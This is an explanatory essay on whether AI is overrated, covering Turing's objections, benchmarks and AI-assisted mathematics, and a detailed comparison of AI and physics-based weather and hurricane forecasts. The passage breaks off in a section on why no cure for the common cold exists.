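# Is AI Overestimated or Underestimated? How Present Limits and Rates of Progress Are Weighed

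## What do people disagree about when they call AI overrated or underrated?

People disagree about how good artificial intelligence (AI) is at tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter, playing chess or writing a program. Heads of the companies that build AI systems expect them to transform science and medicine within years. Critics reply that the publicity greatly exaggerates what the systems can do. A popular criticism is that talk of very capable AI is premature because machines cannot yet forecast the weather or cure the common cold.

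The pairing has no known author, but its pattern is old. In *I we/they can put a man on the moon*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, bapopik (2006) collected early uses of a similar saying. In one from March 1966, three years before the first moon landing, then-senator Robert Kennedy argued that a country able to reach the moon by the end of the decade should be able to sort out bargaining rights for farm workers. The humorist Rosby (2019) repeats the medical version in *Dorothy Rosby column for July 23, 2019*, asking why people who can reach the moon still have no remedy for a cold. The cold was already a stock example of overdue progress. In 1962, Robert O'Brien predicted in *Reader's Digest* that it would be cured by 2002, according to Gizmodo's *We're Way Behind Schedule For Curing the Common Cold*.

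Kennedy inferred from one success that others ought to be possible, and the AI sceptic infers a general weakness from one failure. Both assume, with no guarantee that it's true, that tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, so that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones. They also assume that weather and colds rank fairly low on that scale because they are familiar.

Some informed critics no longer make the part of the claim about weather. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) doubts the grander forecasts about AI but lists weather forecasting, coding and mathematics as fields it has already changed. He remains skeptical about cures because they require experiments on living systems that take years to respond.

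Still, there is a stronger case for asking AI for a cure than sceptics usually make. Company executives chose medicine as their showpiece. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) describes the promise to cure cancer as one of the most common arguments they make, and Mukunda reports a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Huffington (2026), in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, calls promises of that kind overblown and oversimplified. Sceptics who ask for a cure are holding the executives to their word. They can also appeal to a principle that Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, puts among the basics of rationality, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. If a technology is about to remake the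 world, some of its achievements should by now be plain to people who have never read a table of test scores, as a cure for the common cold would be.

This argument is about the burden of proof, and it is sound up to a point. A sceptic can make it without believing that machines will never cure anything. But the promises were about the future, so the absence of a cure today doesn't refute them, though it leaves them unsupported. Demanding achievements that anyone can see would also exclude many real ones, since only specialists can judge most scientific work.

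### Which machine, and compared with whom?

A *language model* is a general system that learns from very large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A *specialised model* does one task, such as forecasting the weather some days ahead from today's conditions. People call both "AI", which causes confusion when they argue about whether AI is overrated or underrated.

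The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term was marketing from its first use, in a proposal for a summer project held at Dartmouth in 1956, and that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Systems that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, transcribe speech or generate text have little in common. In her view, grouping them together helps sell them because it suggests a single technology that can handle everything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complains that people who treat present AI as an instance of general intelligence think it is more advanced than it is. The same confusion can lead people to underestimate AI. Someone who sees a chatbot get a sum wrong and concludes that AI cannot be good at forecasting the weather is judging one system by the failure of a different one.

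Bender's point also applies to the sceptical claim, since a weather model and a chatbot are as different as the systems on her list. It applies less well among language models, which have become rather general. Mukunda cites Anthropic's own count that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company's engineers merge. Mathematicians at Anthropic also use Claude on open problems.

Researchers compare AI systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score means little without a *human baseline*, which is how well people, or a particular group of people, do on the same tasks under the same conditions. The choice of group matters a lot. Williams notes that an AI system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, so the score compares the system with the most gifted pupils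 and doesn't show how it compares with professional mathematicians. Nobody has cured the common cold, so an AI system that fails to cure it is doing no worse than people.

People often use *hype* loosely for any enthusiasm they do not share. A more useful meaning is claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence, whoever makes them. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, an essay from the time of the early language model GPT-3, describes an example. A team at Google Health had reported in *Nature* that its program outperformed humans at diagnosing breast cancer. Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a computational genomics researcher, objected that the team had not disclosed enough of its methods and code, and called the report "more an advertisement for cool technology" than a reproducible study. Because his complaint was about missing evidence, the announcement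 would still have been hype when the team made it, even if the program was as good as they said.

### Capability, reliability and effect

Two people discussing the same AI system can still misunderstand each other, because "good at" can refer to several properties. *Capability* is what a system can do under good conditions, even if it doesn't do so every time or nobody uses it that way. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task. *Real-world effect* is how outcomes change once the system is in use, such as the number of patients who recover or the hours of warning before a storm.

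A system that solves a hard problem once in ten attempts is capable but unreliable. How much this matters depends on how quickly and safely its attempts can be checked. A programmer with a good automatic test can throw away nine bad programs in a few minutes, but a doctor cannot try ten treatments on a patient and keep the one that worked. Williams cites a well-known measure of progress that tracks the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That is a reasonable standard for finding out what is possible, but it is too low for work such as payroll.

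AI's practical effects can lag behind both its present abilities and its rate of progress. Mukunda illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that 4% of its cost went to Los Alamos, the laboratory where the famous physicists worked, and 80% to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The comparison suits medicine, where an idea for a drug needs much more work before it can treat patients. It suits software and mathematics less well, because thinking is most of the work in those fields.

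A recent case shows how these properties lead people to different opinions. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge said he had steered the research towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the work took six weeks and that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result. On 22 November, Williams wrote that independent checkers had verified it. The hypothesis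 has no immediate practical applications.

Suppose that a number theorist and a hospital manager both accept all this. The number theorist says that AI is underrated, because her colleagues wrongly assumed that machines would be no help with a problem this deep. The manager says that AI is overrated, because he has heard for years that it will cure diseases, and a theorem about primes has not helped his patients. Neither is mistaken, because she is judging capability against her colleagues' low expectations, while he is judging real-world effect against executives' promises. Calling AI "overrated" means comparing it with somebody's rating, but people seldom say whose. An engineer at the same hospital could agree with both of them and add that one proof, produced with an expert's guidance, is little evidence of how often the system would succeed on other problems.

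The date of a claim about AI matters as much as its definitions. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a staff member asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed. But it made progress on a related question. The hypothesis concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of its zeros obey Riemann's rule. Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself, and it may well have been right about those techniques. A critic who said in August that AI could not prove the Riemann hypothesis was correct at the time, but anyone who took the remark as a forecast for the year would have been wrong within little more than three months. One quick reversal does not show that AI's other shortfalls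 will close as fast, and mathematics is unusually favorable to AI because a computer can check every line.

Many writers on AI mix claims about the present and the future in a single sentence. O'Reilly (2026), in *AI will not save us*, holds that AI is bad at much of what it is supposed to do well and has "no credible path" to a tenth of what its boosters promise. Evidence about today's products can support the first claim, but the second is a forecast and needs evidence about rates of change, which O'Reilly's complaints about current products do not supply. The AI entrepreneur and writer Gary Marcus is more careful. In the near term, he expects AI to help fight disease mainly by giving people better tools, and he considers radical new discovery less likely. Williams also distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. He thinks the best sceptical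 arguments apply to the speed and scale, not the direction.

### Turing's list of disabilities

Alan Turing addressed an early form of this dispute in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when hardly anybody had seen a computer. He proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers, and then worked through nine objections to the idea that machines could think. People who raise the fifth, "Arguments from Various Disabilities", grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist that no one will ever make one do X. The examples of X that Turing had met included being kind or funny, knowing right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, making a mistake, using words properly and doing something really new.

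Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these statements, and he thought the belief came from their experience of machines. A man sees thousands of machines in his life that are ugly, built for a narrow purpose, and useless for a slightly different one, so he concludes that machines must be like that. Turing called this "scientific induction", meaning drawing a general conclusion from observed cases, and held that people do it largely without knowing it, as a burnt child does when he avoids the fire.

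Turing replied first that human works and customs are poor material for induction unless one surveys a great many of them. Otherwise one reasons like the English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Second, he argued that many of the limitations came from the very small storage capacity of most machines, and storage was growing. Until fairly recently, he noted, room for even a thousand digits had been very rare. He thought the complaint that a machine showed little diversity of behaviour was just another way of saying that it could not store much.

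He also suspected that no demonstration would satisfy some critics. If someone described how a machine might do one of the things on the list, they would find the method "rather base" because it was mechanical. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* attributes to Larry Tesler the remark that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which describes the same habit of no longer regarding a task as significant once a computer can do it.

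Turing's advice to look for the cause of a limitation still holds. If a limitation comes from something engineers are already changing, it is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do next year. His reply is also decisive against claims that machines will never do something, at least when the only support for those claims is a lifetime's experience with less capable machines.

This objection to induction is much weaker against claims that machines cannot do something yet, such as the claim about weather and colds. An induction from past machines can be sound when the sample is broad and the cause persists. A sceptic in 1950 who inferred from existing machines that machines are useless outside their narrow purpose would have been right for about half a century. In 1998, when far more storage was available, the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth still told *Scientific American*'s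 essayist that a program for a specialised task such as chess does not adapt easily to other purposes, so limited storage was not the whole cause. Induction is sounder still for cures. If Mukunda is right that cures are delayed by how slowly living bodies respond, experience with earlier research tools is a fair guide to the next one, because the obstacle is outside the machine.

Turing's warning about generalizing from small samples also applies to optimists. Those who argue that machines will go on improving because they have improved every year are generalizing from what people have built over a short time. Later in the paper, Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own views, and that if he had, he would not have taken such pains to point out his opponents' fallacies.

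Measured forecast errors can settle whether machines can forecast the weather. The lack of a cure for the common cold is harder to interpret, because the cause may be weak machines or it may be the biology and the slowness of trials. Which it is determines whether the missing cure counts against AI at all. Both examples also raise the questions of how far one failure or success should change anyone's estimate of a machine, and why popular impressions are too high on some matters and too low on others. Comparing benchmark scores with real work can show whether the scores overstate or understate what AI can do. The history of trends helps show how long past improvement can outweigh a present shortfall, and the record of old forecasts helps show whether enthusiasts or doubters have erred more. We need these answers to weigh present limits and rates of improvement together and to judge how much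 of the sceptic's claim holds up.

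## Can machines forecast the weather?

Machines have forecast the weather since 1950, the year of Turing's paper. That spring a team that included the meteorologist Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann ran the first numerical forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, which needed about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast. Today every large weather service depends on computers. Taken literally, the sceptic's claim was out of date long before chatbots appeared. Sceptics may instead mean that AI systems that learn from data cannot forecast the weather as well as the methods meteorologists already had. Weather services can check this because they routinely compare their forecasts with what happened.

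### Forecasting with physics

A conventional forecast begins with measurements of temperature, pressure, humidity and wind from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. These measurements leave gaps and contain errors, so a weather centre combines them with its most recent short forecast, weighting each by its usual accuracy. The result is an *analysis*, a complete estimate of the atmosphere's current state.

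A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and applies the equations of fluid motion and heat to every cell. Starting from the analysis, it calculates conditions a few minutes later, uses those to calculate the next few minutes, and continues until it reaches next week. Many meteorologists regard HRES, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), as the best model of this kind. Its grid points are roughly 10 kilometres apart. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than that, so modellers add approximate rules for their combined effect. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting states. The forecast is fairly reliable if the runs in such an *ensemble* stay close together, but not if they scatter.

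For decades this method has gained roughly one day of useful range every ten years, so a five-day forecast is now about as good as a four-day forecast was a decade ago. Hurricane forecasts have also improved steadily. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, estimate that the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has cut its errors in predicting a storm's path one to three days ahead by about 75% over the past two decades. Learned models therefore had to compete with a method that was still improving.

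### Learning from past weather

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, uses no equations of motion. Its developers trained it on ERA5, a *reanalysis* that ECMWF made by running a single modern analysis system over decades of old observations. This gives the same kind of complete picture as a daily analysis, but for the past. The training data covered about four decades from 1979, on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator.

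GraphCast learned one task from that record, predicting the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. It is a neural network, a very long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program compared each prediction with the ERA5 weather for that moment and changed the numbers slightly to reduce the error. To make a real forecast, users start from today's analysis, run the network to predict six hours ahead, and feed the result back in as the new starting point. A ten-day forecast takes forty of these steps.

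Training a learned model takes a lot of computing, but developers do it only once for each version. The trained model can then produce a forecast in minutes on a standard laptop, while a physics-based model takes hours on a supercomputer, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). NOAA, the US agency that runs the National Weather Service, estimates that the AI version of its global model needs 0.3% as much computing as the physics-based version.

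GraphCast's training penalised the square of each error, which favoured blurred forecasts when the outcome was uncertain. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, a weak storm spread over both paths, which nobody expects to happen. GenCast, which DeepMind published in 2024, avoids this by producing many separate forecasts, called an ensemble. It begins each 12-hour step with random noise and refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere, given the states just before it. Different noise leads to different but realistic weather, so if 30 of 50 runs bring the storm ashore, the estimated chance of landfall is 60%. DeepMind's newest weather model, WeatherNext 3, also produces ensembles, and ECMWF runs its own AI models in single and ensemble versions.

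### Forecast skill and the 2025 hurricane season

Hurricanes are a good test because NHC issues a forecast every six hours and later checks each one against a careful reconstruction of the storm. The 2025 season was also the first in which it used AI models in live forecasting. The error of a track forecast is the distance between where the forecast put the storm's centre and where the centre was. Some storms are easier to predict than others, so NHC also calculates *forecast skill*, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline forecast:

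skill (%) = 100 × (*e*<sub>b</sub> − *e*<sub>f</sub>) / *e*<sub>b</sub>

Here *e*<sub>b</sub> is the baseline's error and *e*<sub>f</sub> is the error of the forecast being tested. A perfect forecast scores 100, one that equals the baseline scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

Near the end of the season, TechSpot reported a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. DeepMind's five-day forecasts had an average error of 165 nautical miles (about 305 kilometres), which was 54% smaller than the 360 nautical miles for GFS, the US weather service's main physics-based model.

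That result was impressive, but GFS was a weak baseline. Local 10 reports that GFS had its worst hurricane season in more than two decades, largely because of poor forecasts for Hurricane Melissa. NHC's usual baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that projects a storm's path from its current motion and the behavior of past storms, without information about the surrounding atmosphere. The table gives the final Atlantic errors from Cangialosi and colleagues in nautical miles, and the skill against CLIPER5 calculated from them.

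| Forecast | Error at 3 days | Skill at 3 days | Error at 5 days | Skill at 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ensemble mean | 66.5 | 77% | 173.1 | 60% |
| NHC official forecast | 81.4 | 72% | 168.5 | 61% |
| HCCA (corrected blend of models) | 87.4 | 70% | 162.4 | 62% |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 102.7 | 65% | 174.5 | 59% |
| GFS | 128.6 | 56% | 362.3 | 16% |
| CLIPER5 (baseline) | 293.5 | 0% | 428.8 | 0% |

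At five days, GFS was hardly better than a formula that ignores the weather. The error of ECMWF's physics-based model was within two nautical miles of DeepMind's, and NHC's own forecast was slightly more accurate than both. AI had therefore roughly matched the best conventional forecasts at that range, although a comparison with GFS alone would suggest that it had halved the error of conventional forecasting. At three days, however, DeepMind's error was 35% smaller than that of ECMWF's physics-based model and 18% smaller than NHC's.

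Press accounts of the season were enthusiastic. ClickOrlando (2026), summarizing NHC's findings on track, called DeepMind's model the top performer, and Local 10's article said it far outperformed all the others. Cangialosi and colleagues wrote only that the ensemble mean "slightly outperformed" NHC at lead times from 12 to 72 hours. At three days the lead was five points of skill, which looks slight, but that amounts to 15 nautical miles, which matters to a coastal town, so "slightly" seems too modest for the three-day forecasts. The press comparison with GFS greatly overstated the quality of the five-day forecasts.

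Both verdicts rest on fairly few storms. The five-day comparison covers 59 forecasts, many of them made six hours apart for the same few hurricanes, so differences of a few miles mean little. It also leaves out the first two storms of the season, which came before DeepMind's forecasts were available. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind did better at long range, with an error 22% smaller than NHC's at five days. NHC's forecasters also consult a set of models, which included AI models from late June 2025, so the official forecasts that DeepMind beat may already reflect some of its ability.

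### Why storm strength was harder

Forecasters also predict a hurricane's *intensity*, its strongest sustained wind. Intensity depends on small features near the storm's centre and on the exchange of heat with the sea, which global models represent poorly. In the final Atlantic figures from Cangialosi and colleagues, DeepMind's intensity error was smaller than NHC's at three of eight lead times, equal at one and larger at four. In the eastern Pacific, it was larger at all eight. These results are less favourable to DeepMind than Local 10's report that it beat NHC's intensity forecasts at most lead times in 2025.

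ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks better than its physics-based model did, but its intensity forecasts showed no skill, meaning they were no better than the simple baseline. Local 10 attributes the poor intensity forecasts to the AI model's training. The ERA5 data it was trained on has a grid too coarse to capture the small, violent core of a hurricane, and a model that learns to minimise average error from such data tends to weaken storms too quickly. A coarse grid hampers physics-based models too, and ECMWF's had little or no skill at forecasting Atlantic intensity in 2025.

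DeepMind addressed the problem by adding historical records of each storm's position and strength to the training data. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that NHC helped, and that its director, Michael Brennan, thinks this is one reason DeepMind's model did better than earlier AI models that were good only at predicting track. ECMWF added a correction to its AI model's output in August 2026. In tests on 2025 storms, this cut the intensity error to a third, according to Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). So far the correction applies only to ECMWF's single forecast, not to its AI ensemble, which forecasters find more useful.

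Turing advised asking what causes a limitation. The AI model's trouble predicting intensity came largely from its training data, and other developers had already shown a way around the problem. It would have been wrong to conclude from the 2025 results that learned models cannot predict how strong a hurricane will be, or to assume that a model with excellent track forecasts must also predict intensity well.

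Storms are most dangerous when they strengthen suddenly. NHC defines *rapid intensification* as a rise of at least 30 knots (about 56 km/h) in a storm's top winds within 24 hours. Across both oceans in 2025, DeepMind's ensemble was the best model at predicting it two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter range. NHC relied largely on DeepMind's output when it forecast that Melissa, then a Category 1 hurricane with winds of 80 miles an hour, would reach Category 5, the highest class. NHC had never made so bold a forecast before, and Melissa did reach Category 5. The forecast gave Jamaica almost three days' notice of an extreme storm.

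### The 2026 season

NHC published its verification of 2025 at the end of the following March. The 2026 figures so far are preliminary and come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Lowry, the hurricane specialist who also wrote Local 10's account, reports that up to 6 September DeepMind had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. At five days, its error was up to 30% smaller than that of NHC's official forecast. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as NHC's, and HCCA, the corrected blend of models, did best. Lowry (2026) adds in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind was still ahead of NHC on track by mid-October.

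The five-day result is more informative than the 2025 result, when DeepMind had no lead over NHC at that range in the Atlantic. But it depends heavily on Pacific storms, because the Atlantic was quiet. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named Atlantic storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane, compared with seven hurricanes in an average year.

Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle in October. The physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and the United States had forecast landfall too far west and at least a day too late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. DeepMind's forecasts got the location right and, three days ahead, the time to within a few hours. NHC's forecasters had followed them closely from their first advisory. The AI ensembles of ECMWF and the US weather service also predicted the track better than their physics-based counterparts, though they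 didn't beat DeepMind's, so the success didn't depend on one company's model. But this was a single storm, and the physics-based models did unusually badly on it.

Google DeepMind (2026) claims that its model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain it equates with about a decade of meteorological progress. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the result appeared in *Nature* in August. The company was assessing its own product, but NHC's figures for 2025 make a gain of that size believable. DeepMind's error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the 65.2 nautical miles of ECMWF's physics-based model at 48 hours.

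NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its blends in 2026 but kept its human forecasters, partly for consistency. An evacuation takes days, and officials cannot plan one around a forecast that changes direction every six hours. Dan Brown, NHC's operations chief, says that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than NHC, but its forecasts at first shifted far more. NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. Brennan found AI models steadier than physics-based ones for Isaias, so unsteadiness is not a fixed weakness of AI models.

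Forecasters also have trouble explaining what a learned model does. McNoldy told KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that he is a little uncomfortable not knowing why the model gets the right answer. When a physics-based model is wrong, its developers can look for the equation or observation that caused the error. Forecasters have to judge a neural network mostly by its record, which is good evidence for storms similar to those it has already forecast but weaker evidence for others.

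### Weather without precedent

The rarest weather is often the most destructive, but it hardly affects a model's average score. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested learned models on conditions beyond anything in ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, the training period of most of the models. For each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in those years, and counted any later value beyond those limits as a record. A January day in Siberia could therefore set a heat record if it was warmer than any January day in the same place from 1979 to 2017.

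By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can set records in hundreds of neighbouring cells and do so again twelve hours later. The large number of records makes the averages steadier, but there are far fewer independent tests than records.

Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's HRES with three learned models: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's Fuxi. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better at nearly all lead times. But HRES had smaller errors than every learned model for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest in short forecasts and narrowed beyond five days.

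The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES's error on cold records barely changed as the margin grew, and HRES underestimated extreme heat and wind only mildly. Zhang and colleagues think the learned forecasts have something like a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data, whereas the equations in a physics-based model hold for temperatures that nobody has yet measured.

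Grading forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme can be misleading, because a model that always predicts extremes will score well if nobody counts its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. It also did better when they counted false alarms as well as misses, when they used 2018 instead of 2020, and when they judged the operational versions of the learned models against the same data as HRES.

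The cause is less certain than the result. All three learned models give a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. This alone would make it too mild on days that turn out to be extreme, even if the model could handle new conditions. An ensemble model such as GenCast should have less of this problem. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, because HRES's lead was largest at short range, when the possible outcomes differ little.

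Zhang and colleagues did not test GenCast, WeatherNext 3 or ECMWF's AI models, but they expect ensemble models to have similar trouble with records because developers train them on the same historical data. However, GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. The same may be true of Melissa, which was extreme for Jamaica but far from the first Category 5 hurricane in the historical data. Developers could also add simulated extremes to the training data. An earlier learned model, FourCastNet, became much better at forecasting tropical cyclones when its training data included strong ones.

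### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

No machine can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month, but the reason may lie in the atmosphere rather than in the machines. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that two nearly identical starting states can develop into completely different weather, now called the *butterfly effect*. Errors grow fastest at the smallest scales. A mistake about one thundercloud becomes a mistake about a group of storms within hours, and within days it affects the forecast for a whole region. More precise measurements therefore extend forecasts by less and less.

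Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), which drew on experiments with ECMWF's model and an American one, estimated that forecasts at the time were useful up to around ten days ahead. Cutting the errors in the starting state to a tenth of their size would add at most about five days.

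Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They used GraphCast to make hindcasts, or forecasts of past weather, for dates throughout 2020. Because GraphCast is a neural network, it was practical to calculate how each part of the starting state contributed to later errors, and they used this to adjust the starting states so that the hindcasts matched the actual weather more closely. The adjusted hindcasts kept some skill for as long as 33 days.

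Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing how the weather turned out. The result suggests that GraphCast can reproduce a month of weather from some starting state, but not that anyone could find that state in advance. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%, whereas GraphCast's had fallen by an average of 86% at ten days. Much of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults, and only part of it corrected errors in the analysis.

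Another reason to be careful about using a learned model to measure the limit is that such models may not simulate the butterfly effect, a question Tobias Selz and George Craig examined in a 2023 paper. When they made extremely small changes to the starting state in Pangu-Weather, the differences did not grow at the fast initial rate that theory and physics-based models predict. If the model were right about this, weather would be predictable without limit. When the changes were as large as the errors in today's analyses, Pangu-Weather behaved much like a physics-based model. The flaw therefore hardly affects forecasts for next week, but it undermines claims based on such models about how well weather can be predicted a month ahead.

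The two-week estimate stands for now, though it is not a proven law. If it is about right, no human or machine can reliably forecast the weather for a particular day a month away, and failing to do so is not evidence of a lack of intelligence. Seasonal outlooks, such as the prediction of 2026's very strong El Niño months in advance, are different because they concern averages over months and depend on slow changes in the ocean.

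### Learned models still need physics

Most learned weather models rely on physics-based ones for both their training data and their starting point. The training dataset ERA5 comes from a physics-based model that fills the gaps between old observations. Each new forecast from DeepMind's hurricane model starts from an analysis that ECMWF produces with its physics-based system.

This counts against the idea that AI has made physics-based forecasting unnecessary, but it doesn't make the AI forecasts less accurate. Given the same analysis, DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead much better than ECMWF's own equations did, so it must have learned something useful about how the atmosphere behaves. Physics-based models also build on other people's work, since they use laws of motion that people discovered, and nobody says this means they can't forecast.

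In 2024, ECMWF researchers described GraphDOP, a neural network that uses only observations, both for training and as the starting point for its forecasts, with no reanalysis. It has to learn from the data how raw satellite readings relate to temperature and wind. The researchers reported skilful forecasts of some weather variables up to five days ahead. That is well short of the range of ECMWF's regular forecasts, but it shows that learned models may not always need a physics-based analysis.

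### Which version of the claim survives

Machines, including AI systems, can forecast the weather. Learned models have predicted everyday temperature and wind better than a leading physics-based model, and one of them has predicted hurricane tracks better than the National Hurricane Center's forecasters at most lead times for two seasons. Those forecasters used that model when deciding what to tell people about Melissa and Isaias.

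Sceptics can still reasonably make the narrower claim that the learned models tested so far did worse than the best physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Anyone who issues warnings of such weather should therefore run both kinds. Sceptics could add that most learned models depend on physics-based analyses for their starting conditions. The claim about records applies to models of GraphCast's generation, and a similar test of WeatherNext 3 or ECMWF's AI ensemble could show whether it also holds for the current generation.

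Hurricane forecasts are still inexact, even with AI's help. NHC's maps show where a storm's centre will probably go as a cone, wide enough to contain two-thirds of the centre's recent forecast errors. For the Atlantic in 2026, the cone's radius was 62 nautical miles (about 115 kilometres) at two days and 200 (about 370 kilometres) at five, so people hundreds of kilometres apart may have to prepare for the same hurricane. If a forecast had to be exact to succeed, nobody could forecast the weather, with or without AI. Skill at forecasting is also not necessarily a sign of ability at anything else, since a model that predicts a hurricane's path cannot help treat a cold.

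## Why has no machine cured the common cold?

Many viruses can cause a cold, which is a set of symptoms such as a runny nose, a sore throat and a cough. Rhinoviruses cause more than half of all colds, according to *Seasonality and Genotype Diversity of Human Rhinoviruses during an Eight-Year Period*. Seasonal coronaviruses, adenoviruses and several other families cause many of the rest, so even a drug that stopped every rhinovirus would leave a lot of people with colds.

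### What a cure would have to do

Rhinovirus has 169 known types by that article's count (80 in species A, 32 in B and 57 in C), and other counts are around 180. Catching one type gives little immunity to the others, so people keep catching colds all their lives. The types differ most in the *capsid*, the protein shell around the virus's genes. Antibodies recognise the capsid, so a conventional vaccine made from one strain would protect against few of the others.

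Rhinoviruses also enter cells in different ways. The review *Broad-spectrum host-targeting antivirals for rhinovirus infections* describes three kinds of protein on human cells that they attach to. Most of species A and all of species B use one, twelve types of species A use another, and species C uses a third. A drug that blocked only one of these proteins would not stop the rhinoviruses that use the other two.

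Some parts of the virus hardly vary. Every rhinovirus needs an enzyme called 3C protease to cut its newly made protein into working pieces, and another called 3D polymerase to copy its genes. *Target-Based Antiviral Drug Development Against Human Respiratory Viruses* rates both as attractive targets for a drug against all strains. But rupintrivir, which blocks the protease, failed to suppress rhinovirus infections in patients, according to Live Science's *'Nose-in-a-dish' reveals why the common cold hits some people hard*. Rhinoviruses can also quickly evolve resistance to a treatment.

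How ill people get depends partly on their own immune response. Ellen Foxman's team at Yale University grew the lining of the human nose in a dish and infected it with a rhinovirus. The virus usually infected only about 1% of the cells. When the researchers blocked the signals of interferons, proteins that warn cells of a virus, the virus infected more than 30%, and the cells produced far more mucus protein and inflammatory molecules. A drug that calmed this overreaction might relieve symptoms, but the body needs some inflammation to fight the infection.

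Most colds clear up within about a week without treatment. *DMSO might impact ligand binding, capsid stability, and RNA interaction* points out that patients will only accept a medicine that noticeably shortens the symptoms and has practically no side effects. People with cancer will often take a drug that makes them feel ill for months, but few people would take a drug that makes them feel ill to get rid of a cold a day sooner.

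### Why regulators refused pleconaril

Chemists came close to a treatment more than twenty years ago with a drug called pleconaril. It stiffens the virus's capsid by fitting into a small pocket there, so the virus cannot attach properly to a cell or release its genes inside. In trials, pleconaril eased symptoms early and shortened colds by about a day, according to the review *Advances in the Treatment of Enterovirus-D68 and Rhinovirus Respiratory Infections*.

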